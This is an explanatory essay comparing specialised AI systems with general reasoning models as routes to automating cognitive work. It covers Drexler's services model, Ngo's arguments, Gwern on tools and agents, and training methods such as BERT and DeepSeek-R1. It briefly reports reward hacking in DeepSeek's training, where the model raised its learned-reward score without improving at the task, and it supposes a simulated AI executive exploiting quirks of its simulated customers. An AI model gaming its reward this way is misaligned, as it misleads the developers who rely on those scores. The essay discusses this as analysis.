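# Specialised tools versus general reasoning as the route to AI automation of cognitive work

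## What counts as a specialised system and what counts as general reasoning

Cognitive work is work whose product is a judgement, a text, a calculation or a design, as opposed to a physical change in the world. Artificial intelligence (AI) could take it over by two routes. Developers could build many cheap systems, one to read X-rays, another to sort customer complaints, and so on through the economy. Or they could build general models that reason their way through tasks nobody prepared them for. The routes differ in what they cost, in which kinds of work they reach first, and in what they suggest about the date of artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do nearly all cognitive work. (Forecasters define AGI in several ways, and their dates shift with the definition.)

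A task is a piece of work with a recognisable starting point and a result that someone can judge, such as translating a letter or finding the fault in a program. A job is a bundle of tasks plus the knowledge of context needed to decide which task to do next and how well to do it. An AI system automates a task when it does the task to an acceptable standard without a person doing the main part. It automates a job only when it does this for nearly all of the job's tasks and also decides which to do next, so a firm can automate many tasks and still employ everyone it employed before.

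A specialised system is an AI system that its developers trained or built to do one task or a narrow family of tasks. A general model is a single trained model that people use for many unrelated tasks, usually by instructing it in words. General reasoning is the ability to work out how to do a task for which the system had little or no specific training. A general model does not always use this ability. For example, when a user asks for a routine that sorts a list, the model produces code that appeared thousands of times in its training data. Finding the loopholes in a board game that the user invented that morning requires more general reasoning, because much less of the training data is relevant.

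### Ngo's two approaches

The AI researcher Richard Ngo named the two routes when the language model GPT-3 was new, and later writers often use his terms. In the task-based approach, developers get a system to do well at many tasks by optimising it for each one. Ngo compares this to electricity, a powerful and general technology that still required engineers to design each application separately. In the generalisation-based approach, a system takes on a new task by reusing skills it learned on different ones. He gives the example of humans, who can do accountancy or law even though evolution and childhood trained them on almost nothing similar. He expects jobs with little training data, such as running a company, to need the generalisation-based approach.

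Ngo treats the two approaches as ends of a spectrum, partly because the way people divide work into tasks is fairly arbitrary. For example, AlphaZero, a game-playing program, trained by playing against itself. Humans play in a different style, so a match against one could count as the same task or as a new task to which AlphaZero generalised. Most claims about generalisation have this problem, because the more finely someone divides tasks, the more of a model's work will count as new rather than as a repeat of its training. It seems safer to ask how different the work is from anything in the training, and whether training on one task improved performance on another, which is called transfer.

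### From one model per task to agents

In 2018, developers normally built a separate model for each language task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) greatly reduced the work this took by splitting training into two stages. The first stage, pretraining, needs no human labels. The researchers gave the model about 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia, hid 15% of the word fragments, and adjusted the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it predicted the hidden fragments well. The second stage, fine-tuning, is further training of an existing model on data from a particular task or field. To classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, the researchers added one output layer and trained on 67,000 labelled examples, and the larger of their two models got 94.9% right. Other tasks had between 2,500 and 392,000 examples. Fine-tuning took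 at most an hour on a single Google AI processor, and BERT set records on eleven tasks. Each task still had its own model, although all of them started from the same pretrained weights.

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, dropped the second stage, fine-tuning. Their model, GPT-3, had 175 billion weights, compared with 340 million in the larger version of BERT, and they did not adjust those weights for individual tasks. Instead, they described the task in the prompt, the text the model reads before it answers. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with zero-shot prompts, 68.0% with one-shot prompts and 71.2% with few-shot prompts. The few-shot score was then the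 highest for any system that answered without looking anything up, including fine-tuned ones.

Prompting saved users from collecting thousands of labelled examples, but on many tasks it was less accurate than fine-tuning. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (Kaliaperumal, 2026), a review of eight years of methods, reports that GPT-3 scored 71.8 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, while the fine-tuned model T5 had reached 90.3. The gap mattered less once developers began, around 2022, to train general models on people's preferences between answers. This training made the models follow plain instructions far more reliably and led to ChatGPT.

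The next change was to train the reasoning itself. OpenAI trained o1, released in 2024, to reason well by writing out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. A few weeks later, *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described a method that others could follow. It uses reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and shifts towards whatever scored well. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated task with automatic scoring in which the model can practise. The method works best on verifiable tasks, whose results can be checked easily and reliably, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests.

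For each question, DeepSeek's procedure draws 16 answers from the current model, gives each a reward r, and computes how far each stands above the rest of its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0 (leaving aside a second reward for using the required format). Each right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6, and the update makes answers like the right ones more likely. If all 16 are wrong, they all score the same and the model learns nothing from that question. Trained this way, without worked solutions to copy, the first version of the model, R1-Zero, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a 2024 mathematics competition. Its reasoning grew longer during training, although nobody had asked for longer answers.

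R1-Zero also mixed Chinese and English within its reasoning and was weak at writing and open-ended questions, which have no answer key. DeepSeek fixed these problems with ordinary examples of good writing and with a reward model, a second network trained on 66,000 pairs of better and worse answers to score helpfulness. DeepSeek used its scores only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking, in which the model raised its score without doing the task better. The risk of hacking a learned reward model is the main practical reason that current training favours verifiable tasks.

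DeepSeek then passed the skill on to smaller models by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one. The idea got its name from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. A large image classifier that sees a BMW will answer "car", but it also gives a tiny probability to "garbage truck" and a far tinier one to "carrot", and those ratios carry a good deal of what it has learned about which things resemble each other. To bring them out, the three researchers soften the large model's probabilities with a temperature T:

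qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the model's raw score for answer i, and qᵢ is the resulting probability. A higher T flattens the distribution, and the small model is trained to match this flattened distribution. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors, and a small network trained in the usual way made 146. The same small network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's flattened distribution.

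Distillation and fine-tuning both let a developer turn a general system into a specialised one. Hinton and colleagues started each specialist image model from a generalist's weights, then trained it on a mixture of data, half from its own speciality and half from everything else. A small model made in this way costs less to run, but building it also costs money. The break-even volume is the number of uses at which a specialised system's savings repay the cost of building it.

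Since 2025 developers have increasingly used general models as agents. An agent works in a loop: it calls a tool such as a search engine or a code interpreter, then uses the result to choose its next step. The software that gives the model tools, memory and instructions is called the harness, and the same model can score quite differently in two harnesses. On SWE-bench Verified, a test built from real bugs in open-source software, Kaliaperumal records a rise from 49% in October 2024 to 97% in July 2026. He also cautions, citing the research organisation METR, that human maintainers would reject a growing share of the repairs that pass the tests. Because agents can work for hours, researchers also measure a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. A 50% time horizon of two hours means the model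 succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

### Narrow training, narrow use and learning something new

These methods give the intermediate points on Ngo's spectrum. A chess engine sits at the task-based end. A small fine-tuned classifier lies a little way in. BERT's film-review model, for example, gained a broad knowledge of English from pretraining but can use it only to output "positive" or "negative". A prompted general model belongs well towards the other end, and a general model with tools perhaps a little further, because it can look up or compute what its training left out. A human worker is the furthest point currently observable, though there is no reason to think it is the limit.

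A single scale from narrow to general is too simple, because calling a system narrow can mean that its developers trained it narrowly, that people use it narrowly, or that it cannot learn a new task. A system is often narrow in one of these senses but not in another.

| | Narrow training? | Narrow use? | Can it take on a new task? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | Yes | Yes | Only if its makers retrain or rebuild it |
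| Small fine-tuned classifier | Broad pretraining, then one task | Yes | Only through fresh fine-tuning |
| Prompted general model | No | Up to the user | From instructions or examples, for as long as they stay in the prompt |
| General model with tools | No | Up to the user | The same, with notes and look-ups to help |
| Human worker | No | Usually, while in one job | Yes, and the learning lasts |

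Legal assistants are the systems people most often misclassify. OpenAI's *Astra for Law leads in legal intelligence* presents a product for law firms that looks specialised, but OpenAI describes it as its general model, GPT-6.2 Astra, configured with a legal search index and instructions for researching a question, weighing authorities and writing the answer. On a benchmark of complete legal assignments from the legal-software company Harvey, the older general model, GPT-6 Astra, met every requirement on 4.6% of assignments. GPT-6.2 Astra did so on 14.6% and the legal configuration on 16.2%, so most of the gain came from a better general model. The configuration made a larger difference on a 120-assignment version of the test run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, where it scored 20.8% against 15.0% without it, or about seven extra assignments. OpenAI chose which results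 to publish, and the differences are small in absolute terms. Still, at least some products called "legal AI" are general models configured for legal work, which makes them evidence for general reasoning rather than for the specialised route.

General models can also be narrowly trained, to varying degrees. Kaliaperumal argues that reinforcement learning on verifiable tasks lets a laboratory improve a model's ability in a field of its choice. A single model may therefore have had months of practice at programming and almost none at planning a funeral. It is general by the definition above because people use it for both, but it is much less clear whether it is doing general reasoning when it writes a program.

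The ability to learn a new task also takes two forms. GPT-3 could use an invented word correctly after a single definition, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues call this in-context learning, a term they say leaves open whether the model learns the task on the spot or recognises a pattern from its training. Either way, the effect lasts only as long as the text is in the prompt. On-the-job learning, also called continual learning, is lasting improvement from experience and feedback during use. A new paralegal who hears in March that a certain judge dislikes long footnotes will still know it in June. A general model with fixed weights can use that fact in June only if the harness has stored a note and puts it back into the prompt. The two camps disagree about how well such notes substitute for real learning.

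In late November 2026, general models hold all the top places in the broad rankings. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several kinds of test, with 65 points. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts GPT-6.2 Astra second, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60 and Claude Opus 5.5 at 59. Fable 5.2's lead depends on how much computation the user pays for. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that at a setting below its maximum, Fable 5.2 only ties with its rivals at 62. The lead also depends on the field. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law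 and materials science. They rank GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but call it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis likewise found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra on its index of coding agents.

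## The case that specialised systems will do most of the work

The most developed argument for the specialised route is Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, published in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on the language model GPT-2. Drexler was responding to a common picture of advanced AI, in which someone builds a single agent with its own goals and the agent rewrites itself until it surpasses people at everything. He thought this picture started from an idealised human decision-maker instead of from what AI developers do, which is carry out research and provide services. He asked where continuing that work would lead.

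### General ability without a general system

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a client, which may be a person or another program. The system delivers a limited result using limited time and resources, then stops. His main example is translation. A superb translation system might need very broad training to gain deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology, and Drexler does not object to that. The system stays specialised because its developers optimise it for quality and efficiency at translation, and by that standard any computation used for something else is wasted.

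His argument that services like this could add up to general intelligence goes roughly as follows:

1. Advances in AI will let developers automate all human tasks, a little at a time.
2. The parts of AI research that people still do are human tasks.
3. AI will therefore gradually automate and speed up AI research.
4. Building a new service is also a set of tasks, so AI will gradually take that over too, and new services will arrive faster.
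5. Eventually the collection of services can produce a system for almost any task that a client asks for.

Drexler treats step 1 as common ground among people who take advanced AI seriously. The controversial claim is that separate, bounded systems could carry out the later steps. He thinks they could, because AI research splits into jobs such as inventing training algorithms, writing benchmarks, searching for better network designs and designing chips. These jobs depend on one another only loosely, and none requires competence at everything. By 2017 researchers had already used automated search to find improved network designs and training rules. People still had to define the search space, and Drexler expected this to continue for some time. But he thought even narrow automation could speed up progress a lot, because so much of research is routine testing of existing ideas.

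Step 4 works in the same way. To build a new service, someone has to work out what the client wants, ask for clarification, propose a design, build and test it, monitor it in use, and upgrade it in response to feedback. Drexler counts each of these tasks as a service that AI could supply, so in effect he proposes to automate the development of specialised systems.

Drexler then defines general intelligence as the open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and attributes it to the whole collection rather than to any one member. Similarly, the residents of a large city can collectively set a broken leg and audit a bank, although perhaps none of them can do both. Ngo (2019) points out in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* that Drexler had taken a similar approach to nanotechnology, where he favoured a form of manufacturing over self-replicating machines.

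### Learning and competence

Drexler distinguishes the ability to learn from competence already acquired. He uses this distinction to answer the objection that most jobs involve learning, so automation has to wait for a system that learns like an employee. People call a child intelligent because she learns quickly, and an expert intelligent because of what he can already do. If a drug stopped a brilliant scientist from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve the problem in front of her, and nobody would say she had lost her intelligence.

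In humans, learning and competence are tightly linked, but AI developers routinely separate them. They run a learning algorithm and release a fixed copy of the result, which no longer learns. Any further learning happens at the developer. For example, a fleet of self-driving cars can collect millions of miles of experience a day. The developer trains on all of it, and every car downloads the improved version, whereas a human driver learns mostly from their own driving.

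The argument for central learning seems right for knowledge that many users need, but less convincing for knowledge that matters in only one workplace, such as a particular judge's dislike of long footnotes. A supplier could train a system on one law firm's experience for that firm alone, but it would lose the advantage of pooling that made central learning attractive. How much this matters depends on how much local knowledge a typical job requires.

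### Why narrow systems might win customers

Under the services model, developers and buyers also have practical reasons to prefer narrow systems. A developer who knows the task can define a good result, test a fixed version thoroughly before anyone relies on it, and decide which data to collect. Each use of the product can then supply more data.

Buyers pay for a job done well enough. A hospital that buys a system to read X-rays gains nothing if the system can also answer questions about contract law. Drexler sees little reason to give a translation product the ability to develop AI systems, and he expects a system optimised for a single task to use fewer resources.

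The argument about testing seems fairly strong, at least for tasks with a clear standard of success. The argument about buyers is weaker than it looks, because it favours specialised systems only if breadth costs extra. If a supplier has already built a general model for other customers, a hospital that wants it to read X-rays may not care that it also knows contract law, but has no reason to pay to have that knowledge removed. Whether a smaller system would save the hospital money depends mostly on how many X-rays the hospital has to read.

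Drexler offered his model partly as advice, since he thought bounded services would be easier to control than a single powerful agent. One can accept the advice and still doubt the forecast. For example, the physicist Anthony Aguirre recommended building AI tools instead of AGI in a 2025 essay, which is a policy proposal rather than a forecast.

### Hanson on small pieces

The economist Robin Hanson reaches a similar conclusion from the history of innovation. He calls progress lumpy when most of its value arrives in a few large advances, and he thinks that innovation is rarely like this. Most of the value usually comes from a great many small improvements, each useful in a limited area. Open Philanthropy (2016), in notes on a conversation with him, gives the example of Google, whose advances in software brought it a large advantage in its own industry but a small one relative to the world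 economy. Hanson expects intelligence to be fragmented in the same way, so that a key insight in one area would not give an AI system an advantage in all of them. (He also expects human-level AI much later than most forecasters do.)

Some people saw AlphaGo Zero, which mastered the board game Go without learning from human games, as a counterexample. Hanson replied that one large advance, like one large earthquake, should not much change anyone's estimate of the overall pattern. He also proposed checking citations in machine learning, which should be concentrated on unusually few papers if the field advances in unusually large steps. He expected to find that they are not. He acknowledged that this test would not work if citations depend only on a paper's rank within its field, because every field would then show the same spread, however large its biggest advance was. He thought such a dependence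 unlikely.

*How Lumpy AI Services?* (Hanson, 2019) distinguishes this claim from Drexler's, which is about the lumpiness of tasks. Tasks are lumpy if having one system do a large set of them is much more efficient than dividing them up. Hanson compares this to the question economists ask about when a firm should make something itself and when it should buy it. Firms tend to make what they have to coordinate closely with their main decisions, or what they cannot easily specify in a contract. For everything else, smaller firms tend to be more efficient. Marx and Engels expected each industry to end up with one monopolist, and Hanson thinks people who expect one AI system to absorb all tasks are repeating the mistake. He also compares such people to novice programmers, who overestimate how easy it is to build large software without much internal structure.

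The analogy with firms is useful but may mislead in one respect. People specialise largely because learning takes years and nobody can copy a skill from one person to another. A firm that needs both legal and chemical expertise has to hire a lawyer and a chemist, but a trained model can hold both skills in the same weights, and its owner can copy it at almost no cost. Hanson's point about coordination and contracts also applies to software, but much of the usual reason for dividing labour does not.

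BERT also fits his argument somewhat poorly, because one change in method set records on eleven tasks at once. But all eleven were language tasks, so he could reasonably call this a large advance within one industry.

### How Drexler revised the picture

Drexler revisited his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He concluded that the abstract model had held up well, although the technology was very different from what he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single kind of general model could translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code.

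He responded that generality is a starting point for specialisation. Developers adapt a broad model to a role through fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or instructions in the prompt, which he thought improved performance, lowered costs and made behaviour more reliable. He still expected the best general products to use several models, with the most versatile ones interpreting what people want and coordinating the others.

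In 2019 Drexler had argued that combining every ability in one agent would be more complicated than building separate services. He later accepted that language models had weakened this argument significantly, though not decisively. He thought general agents might be easier to build than he had assumed, and that someone would probably build them. But he still knew of no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than an equally capable group of task-focused ones.

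This is a larger concession than it may appear. In the 2019 version, developers do most of the work of automation separately for each task, whereas in the 2023 version they do most of it once, when they build the shared model, and the specialised part can be small. OpenAI's legal product, for example, is a service in Drexler's sense, but it runs on a general model. So Drexler could be right that the economy will run on AI services even if specialised systems do only a small part of the work.

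### A stronger version from 2026

In *An Alternative Trajectory for Generative AI* (2026), Belova, Kansal and colleagues at Princeton University return to the bolder claim that separate specialised models could replace large general ones. They argue that current language models reason deeply only in fields like mathematics and programming, where people have already worked out rigorous abstractions, and they propose to supply such abstractions for other fields.

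A developer would begin by writing down the structure of a field, for example as a knowledge graph, which is a network of facts joined by named relations. A medical graph might record that one drug blocks an enzyme and that the enzyme breaks down a second drug. Software can follow these links to generate a practice question, such as what happens to a patient who takes both drugs, along with the correct answer. The developer would then train a small language model, with perhaps 3 to 32 billion weights, on many such questions. Belova and colleagues think that good textbooks alone would give the model fluency and recall but not much depth, which they expect the structured exercises to add. They avoid letting another language model freely invent the training data, because models trained on such data are often worse.

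Many of these models would form what the authors call a society. A small general-purpose model, the orchestrator, receives the user's question, divides it up, sends each part to the relevant expert and combines the answers. A question about a new medicine might go to a legal model and a biochemistry model. Developers could replace one expert without retraining the rest, and only the experts needed for a question would use energy. The authors say that a single giant model would be redundant if such a society outperformed general models in every field.

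That condition is far from certain, since the society is only a proposal. One of their examples, AlphaGeometry, did solve Olympiad problems by combining a learned model with a symbolic reasoning engine. But geometry has exact rules, and it is much less clear that anyone could write down the structure of law or clinical medicine in enough detail. Another possible explanation for why general models do best at mathematics and programming is that both fields have many verifiable tasks, which suit reinforcement learning. If so, better training environments in other fields would improve general models there too.

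### Ngo's objections

In 2019, Ngo was sympathetic to Drexler's claim that AI services would replace people at most cognitively difficult jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. Deep learning might keep succeeding where training data are plentiful without ever producing systems that reason in general ways. For instance, a system could learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as they do. Ngo disagreed with Drexler mainly about what would come next.

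Ngo doubted that people could divide complex work into separate services. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he went, and draw on broad background knowledge. It is hard to see how a service for understanding ideas would pass all this to a service for writing essays. Ngo did not deny that a capable system would have parts, but he argued that people are not clever enough to specify the best parts and the connections between them, so systems that learned their own internal structure would outcompete designed ones. Rohin Shah, another critic whom Hanson quotes, similarly thought that structured approaches would arrive sooner and need less computation, but that a single system would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build it.

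Drexler can partly answer this, because he never required services to be small. He expected them to be neither atomised nor monolithic, so a task that is hard to divide can stay within one service. Hanson adds that even the best machine-learning systems have a lot of internal structure, and that systems with a much wider scope will need more. But if many valuable tasks are hard to divide, services become broad, and the difference between a very broad service and a general model starts to disappear. Ngo complained that "service" was a fuzzy notion, and the fuzziness is a problem in this case.

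Ngo also pointed out that humans use mostly the same mental faculties for most of their tasks. If many AI services needed similar faculties, it would be more efficient to combine the services in one system, especially if that system could learn new tasks quickly without retraining. Pretraining and prompting have since supported this objection, and Drexler accepts much of it in his revision. But a developer can still distil a cheap specialised system from the combined one, so the combined system need not do the everyday work.

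Ngo's last objection to the forecast was that someone or something has to choose which services to use for an unfamiliar problem, and this requires a broad understanding of the world. Drexler could answer that the coordinator would itself consist of bounded services, but Ngo anticipated this reply and said the question would then be whether such a coordinator could compete. The society of models that Belova and colleagues describe has the same difficulty. They have a lightweight model divide up each question, although this may be the hardest part.

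### Would tools turn into agents?

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues against a related idea, that people could get most of the benefits of AI from tools. A tool shows its answer to a person, who decides what to do, while an agent acts on the answer itself. Gwern argues that agents will have an advantage over tools in business and in intelligence.

The business argument is that people are slow. Suppose human checking takes up a share h of the time that a process needs, and AI makes the rest s times faster. The whole process then speeds up by a factor of

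1 ÷ (h + (1 − h) ÷ s)

If a person's checking takes half the time, even an infinitely fast machine can only double the speed, and if it takes a tenth, the limit is ten times. So as AI improves, the person accounts for more of the remaining delay. People can also make the results worse. In "advanced chess", where humans play with the help of engines, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the engine to catch blunders. By about 2007, Gwern says, wins increasingly came from exploiting the human partner's mistakes.

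On intelligence, Gwern argues that choosing actions helps a system learn and think. It can select the most informative data, spend longer on hard problems, look things up and run experiments. AlphaGo, an earlier Go program, first learned to predict human moves, then became superhuman by playing against itself and exploring positions absent from the human games. Gwern adds that an agent can always behave as a tool by only answering questions, so with enough data it should never do worse than a tool. He concedes that agents can be harder to build and can need much more computation to train.

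These are good reasons to expect agents, but not necessarily general systems. Chess engines and AlphaGo are about as specialised as AI systems get, and Drexler explicitly includes task-focused agents among his services. Many of the choices Gwern describes, such as selecting data and designing networks, are made during development, where Drexler would give them to separate development services. Both writers cite some of the same papers on automated network design.

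On the business argument, Drexler agrees that competition will push people to hand over tactical decisions, where speed matters. He expects less pressure to hand over strategic decisions, because the stakes are higher, there is more time, and people can evaluate the advice. Peter McCluskey, also quoted by Hanson, was only mildly persuaded. He considered a project to cure cancer in which people check each subtask the AI proposes, and guessed that the checks might delay a cure by hours or months. He could not think of a realistic case where the delay would create a strong incentive to use a general agent, but found this one uncomfortably close.

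Gwern's argument does favour generality in one way. Many workplaces already use separate specialised tools, and a person decides which to use and what to do with the results. If competition leads employers to replace that person with AI, the replacement needs a broad understanding of the work, so Ngo's objection about coordination applies again.

### What this view predicts

Someone who thinks that specialised systems will do most of the work should expect to see the following:

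- Automation spreads task by task, beginning where data are plentiful and results are easy to test. AI may do one part of a job very well and the next part badly for years.
- Once a task is common and well understood, buyers move from general models to cheaper systems made for that task.
- AI speeds up AI research through many separate contributions, long before any one system can do a researcher's whole job.
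- Products for complicated work consist of several components with interfaces that engineers can understand, and developers can replace one component without rebuilding the others.
- A lead in one field gives a developer little advantage in unrelated fields.

Some of these observations would be only weak evidence. Gradual automation of research, for example, could also result from slow improvement in general models. The behaviour of buyers and the link between fields are better tests, because if general reasoning wins, most work should stay on general models and progress in one field should often carry over to others. The specialised view would be especially weakened if general models regularly handled unfamiliar tasks without further training, at prices that left little to save by building narrower systems.

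## The case that general reasoning will overtake specialised systems

Ngo expects general models to take over some unfamiliar work because he thinks developers will have no other way to automate it. His main example is the chief executive of a company, who sets strategy, chooses whom to hire and writes speeches. Doing any of these well depends on the company's industry, size, location and culture, on its competitors, on governments, and on how all of them will change over the coming decades. The argument he published in 2020 goes roughly as follows:

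1. Some jobs depend on a very wide range of information about the world.
2. Developers cannot simulate that range well enough to generate training data, as they do for games.
3. Too few people hold such jobs for their records to supply the data instead.
4. So, short of an enormous effort, developers cannot produce a good AI chief executive by training a system on the job directly.
5. AI systems can learn useful skills on other tasks, where data are plentiful, and reuse them.
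6. AI systems will therefore do these jobs by reusing skills, well before anyone can make the enormous effort.

Ngo illustrates the reuse of skills with a hypothetical agent that learns to follow instructions in a simulated world. Even if the simulation is very different from a real office, the agent could still develop planning and learning skills that let it adapt quickly to one.

Ngo's evidence that this can work comes from humans. Evolution gave them the ability to learn quickly, control of their senses and muscles, and social skills. In childhood they also learn language and gain a detailed knowledge of modern society. Adults reuse all of this at work. Ngo thinks abstraction, the ability to notice what different situations have in common, was especially important because it saves people from learning about each situation separately. People can also explain their ideas to one another,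 which lets them make progress over decades instead of waiting for evolution.

Ngo's argument is mainly about executives, entrepreneurs, policymakers and scientists who change the direction of their field. They make up a small part of the workforce, although their decisions affect everyone else's work. Ngo still thought, as he had when commenting on Drexler, that task-specific training would achieve a lot where data are plentiful, for example in self-driving cars and perhaps in most tasks in medicine, law and mathematics. So he could be right about chief executives even if specialised systems do most ordinary office work.

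### How well the premises hold

A chief executive's work seems to depend on very broad context, and direct experience of it seems scarce. If 10,000 companies each recorded 20 major decisions a year, collecting a billion examples would take 5,000 years. Ngo notes that reinforcement learning often needed billions of steps for much simpler tasks. The results of a merger also take years to appear and depend partly on luck.

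However, the systems that needed those billions of steps started from nothing. A pretrained model needs far less data to learn a new task. BERT, for example, learned some of its tasks from as few as 2,500 labelled examples. The shortage of data is therefore less serious than Ngo's comparison suggests, but this is because the model reuses skills it learned on other material, which supports his conclusion.

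The claim about simulation has also become less secure. General models could now play the employees, customers and rivals of a simulated company, and an AI chief executive could practise on them. It's unclear how much this would help, because the system might learn to exploit the quirks of its simulated customers instead of learning to run a business, much as DeepSeek's model learned to exploit its reward model. A developer who took this approach would also be relying on general models to build the specialised one.

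The argument's weakest point is that the job might be divided into parts that do have data. Many firms keep records of whom they hired and how those people performed, and recorded speeches are plentiful. Ngo doesn't rule out that a "herculean" research and engineering effort, perhaps with help from task-based AI systems, could train a system to exceed people at such jobs directly. But Drexler's proposal to automate the development of services would make that kind of effort much easier. If it worked soon enough, specialised systems could take over the chief executive's job before general ones do.

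But the parts of the job are hard to separate, as Ngo objected to Drexler. Whether a candidate would make a good finance director may depend on whether the company plans to buy a rival, which may depend on the result of an election. A hiring system trained on other firms' records would need information about both.

In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo* (2022), Filan asked about single and collective AI systems, and Ngo gave another reason to prefer a single system. Training works well when one feedback signal adjusts the whole system, because all the parts then learn to work together. This is a good argument where feedback is plentiful, but developers lack feedback on a chief executive's whole job. For that job, the argument depends on whether a system can learn to coordinate its parts on other work and then transfer that ability.

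The human comparison shows that some training process can produce skills that transfer this widely, but not that current methods can. Ngo considers the possibility that human intelligence required something special, such as a social "arms race" that made our ancestors good at passing on culture. He thinks developers could recreate most such conditions in artificial environments, and that the brain is too messy for its intelligence to depend on quantum effects. He may be right, but the comparison has another weakness because most chief executives spend decades in related work before they get the job, rather than moving straight from childhood skills to running a company.

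### The bitter lesson

The best-known historical argument for general methods is Rich Sutton's *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that use more computation eventually win by a large margin. Researchers tend to build their own knowledge of a field into their systems, which helps at first, but then progress stalls and a simpler method overtakes these systems as computation gets cheaper. He thinks search (trying out many possibilities) and learning are the two kinds of method that can keep improving as computation increases.

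The machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to capture human understanding of the game. Go followed the same pattern about 20 years later. In a 1970s speech-recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American defence research agency, teams that built in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract lost to teams that used statistics and much more computation.

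All of these winners were specialised, though people sometimes cite the essay as a reason to expect general models to beat specialised ones. The 1997 chess machine, for example, could only play chess. Sutton's lesson is about how a system should get its skill, and a general method can produce a very narrow system. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, make this point using protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape. They argue that as computation grows, developers will need to know less about proteins to build a good system, but focusing the system on proteins will still help.

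Sutton's essay does count against some specialised proposals. Belova and colleagues want people to write down the structure of each field, which looks much like the approach that kept losing to general methods. So does having engineers divide up a chief executive's job by hand. Sutton would expect such designs to help for some years and then hold back progress.

It is less clear how much weight this argument deserves. Sutton chose the examples himself, and he accepts that if computation stayed constant, using human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a system. Ngo told Filan that he was very uncertain how much structure developers should build in. Some methods, such as the tree search that game-playing programs use to explore possible moves, are very useful and seem hard for a network to discover by itself.

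### Skill compared with the ability to acquire it

Testing Ngo's forecast requires measuring whether AI systems are getting better at unfamiliar work, and practice can easily distort that measurement. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) tried to address this problem by proposing that a system's intelligence is how efficiently it acquires new skills over a given range of tasks. The measure accounts for the system's initial knowledge, how much it practised, and how far the test differed from that practice. If two systems start with similar knowledge and practise an unfamiliar card game for the same time, the one that plays better afterwards counts as more intelligent.

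Like Drexler, Chollet separates learning from competence. Drexler wanted to show that fixed competence can be useful, whereas Chollet argues that we can infer little about a system's intelligence from its competence unless we know how it acquired that competence.

Developers can make a system skilled at a task by giving it enough data, even if it generalises poorly. For example, a program could play a video game very well by storing a huge number of situations, each with a good move, and looking up the one most similar to the current situation. It would hardly be generalising at all. Chollet's real-world example is OpenAI Five, which played a restricted version of the video game Dota 2, with 16 characters instead of over 100. After 45,000 years' worth of play, it beat top human players. But when OpenAI let the public play against it, within days non-champions found reliable ways to win.

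So a high score after heavy practice is weak evidence of generality. A general model that has practised programming for months may be excellent at it and no better prepared to run a company. That may not matter to an employer who only wants programs, and Chollet agrees that skill is the right thing to measure when people want a system only for a particular task. His definition matters more for the jobs in Ngo's argument, because developers can't give a model the skill for those jobs through practice.

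Chollet also designed a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles on coloured grids. The puzzles assume only knowledge that he thinks humans are born with, such as basic ideas about objects, numbers and space. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of results on the test, reports that systems with similar accuracy differed by a factor of more than 1,000 in how efficiently they used money or computation.

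*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the objection that the puzzles may measure a talent for this kind of puzzle instead of general intelligence. This seems like a fair criticism of the test, especially for systems whose developers had practised on similar puzzles. It's less damaging to the definition, which Chollet presents as useful rather than as the only correct one.

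Ngo's forecast also doesn't require models to be highly intelligent in Chollet's sense. By Chollet's standard, a model that has read most of the public internet should get less credit for picking up a new skill, because it has had so much experience. But if that training is affordable and the model then needs only a few examples of a new job, it can still take over the job. For automation, the amount of data needed to learn the new job may matter more than the total amount the model has learned from.

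### Are general models reliable enough?

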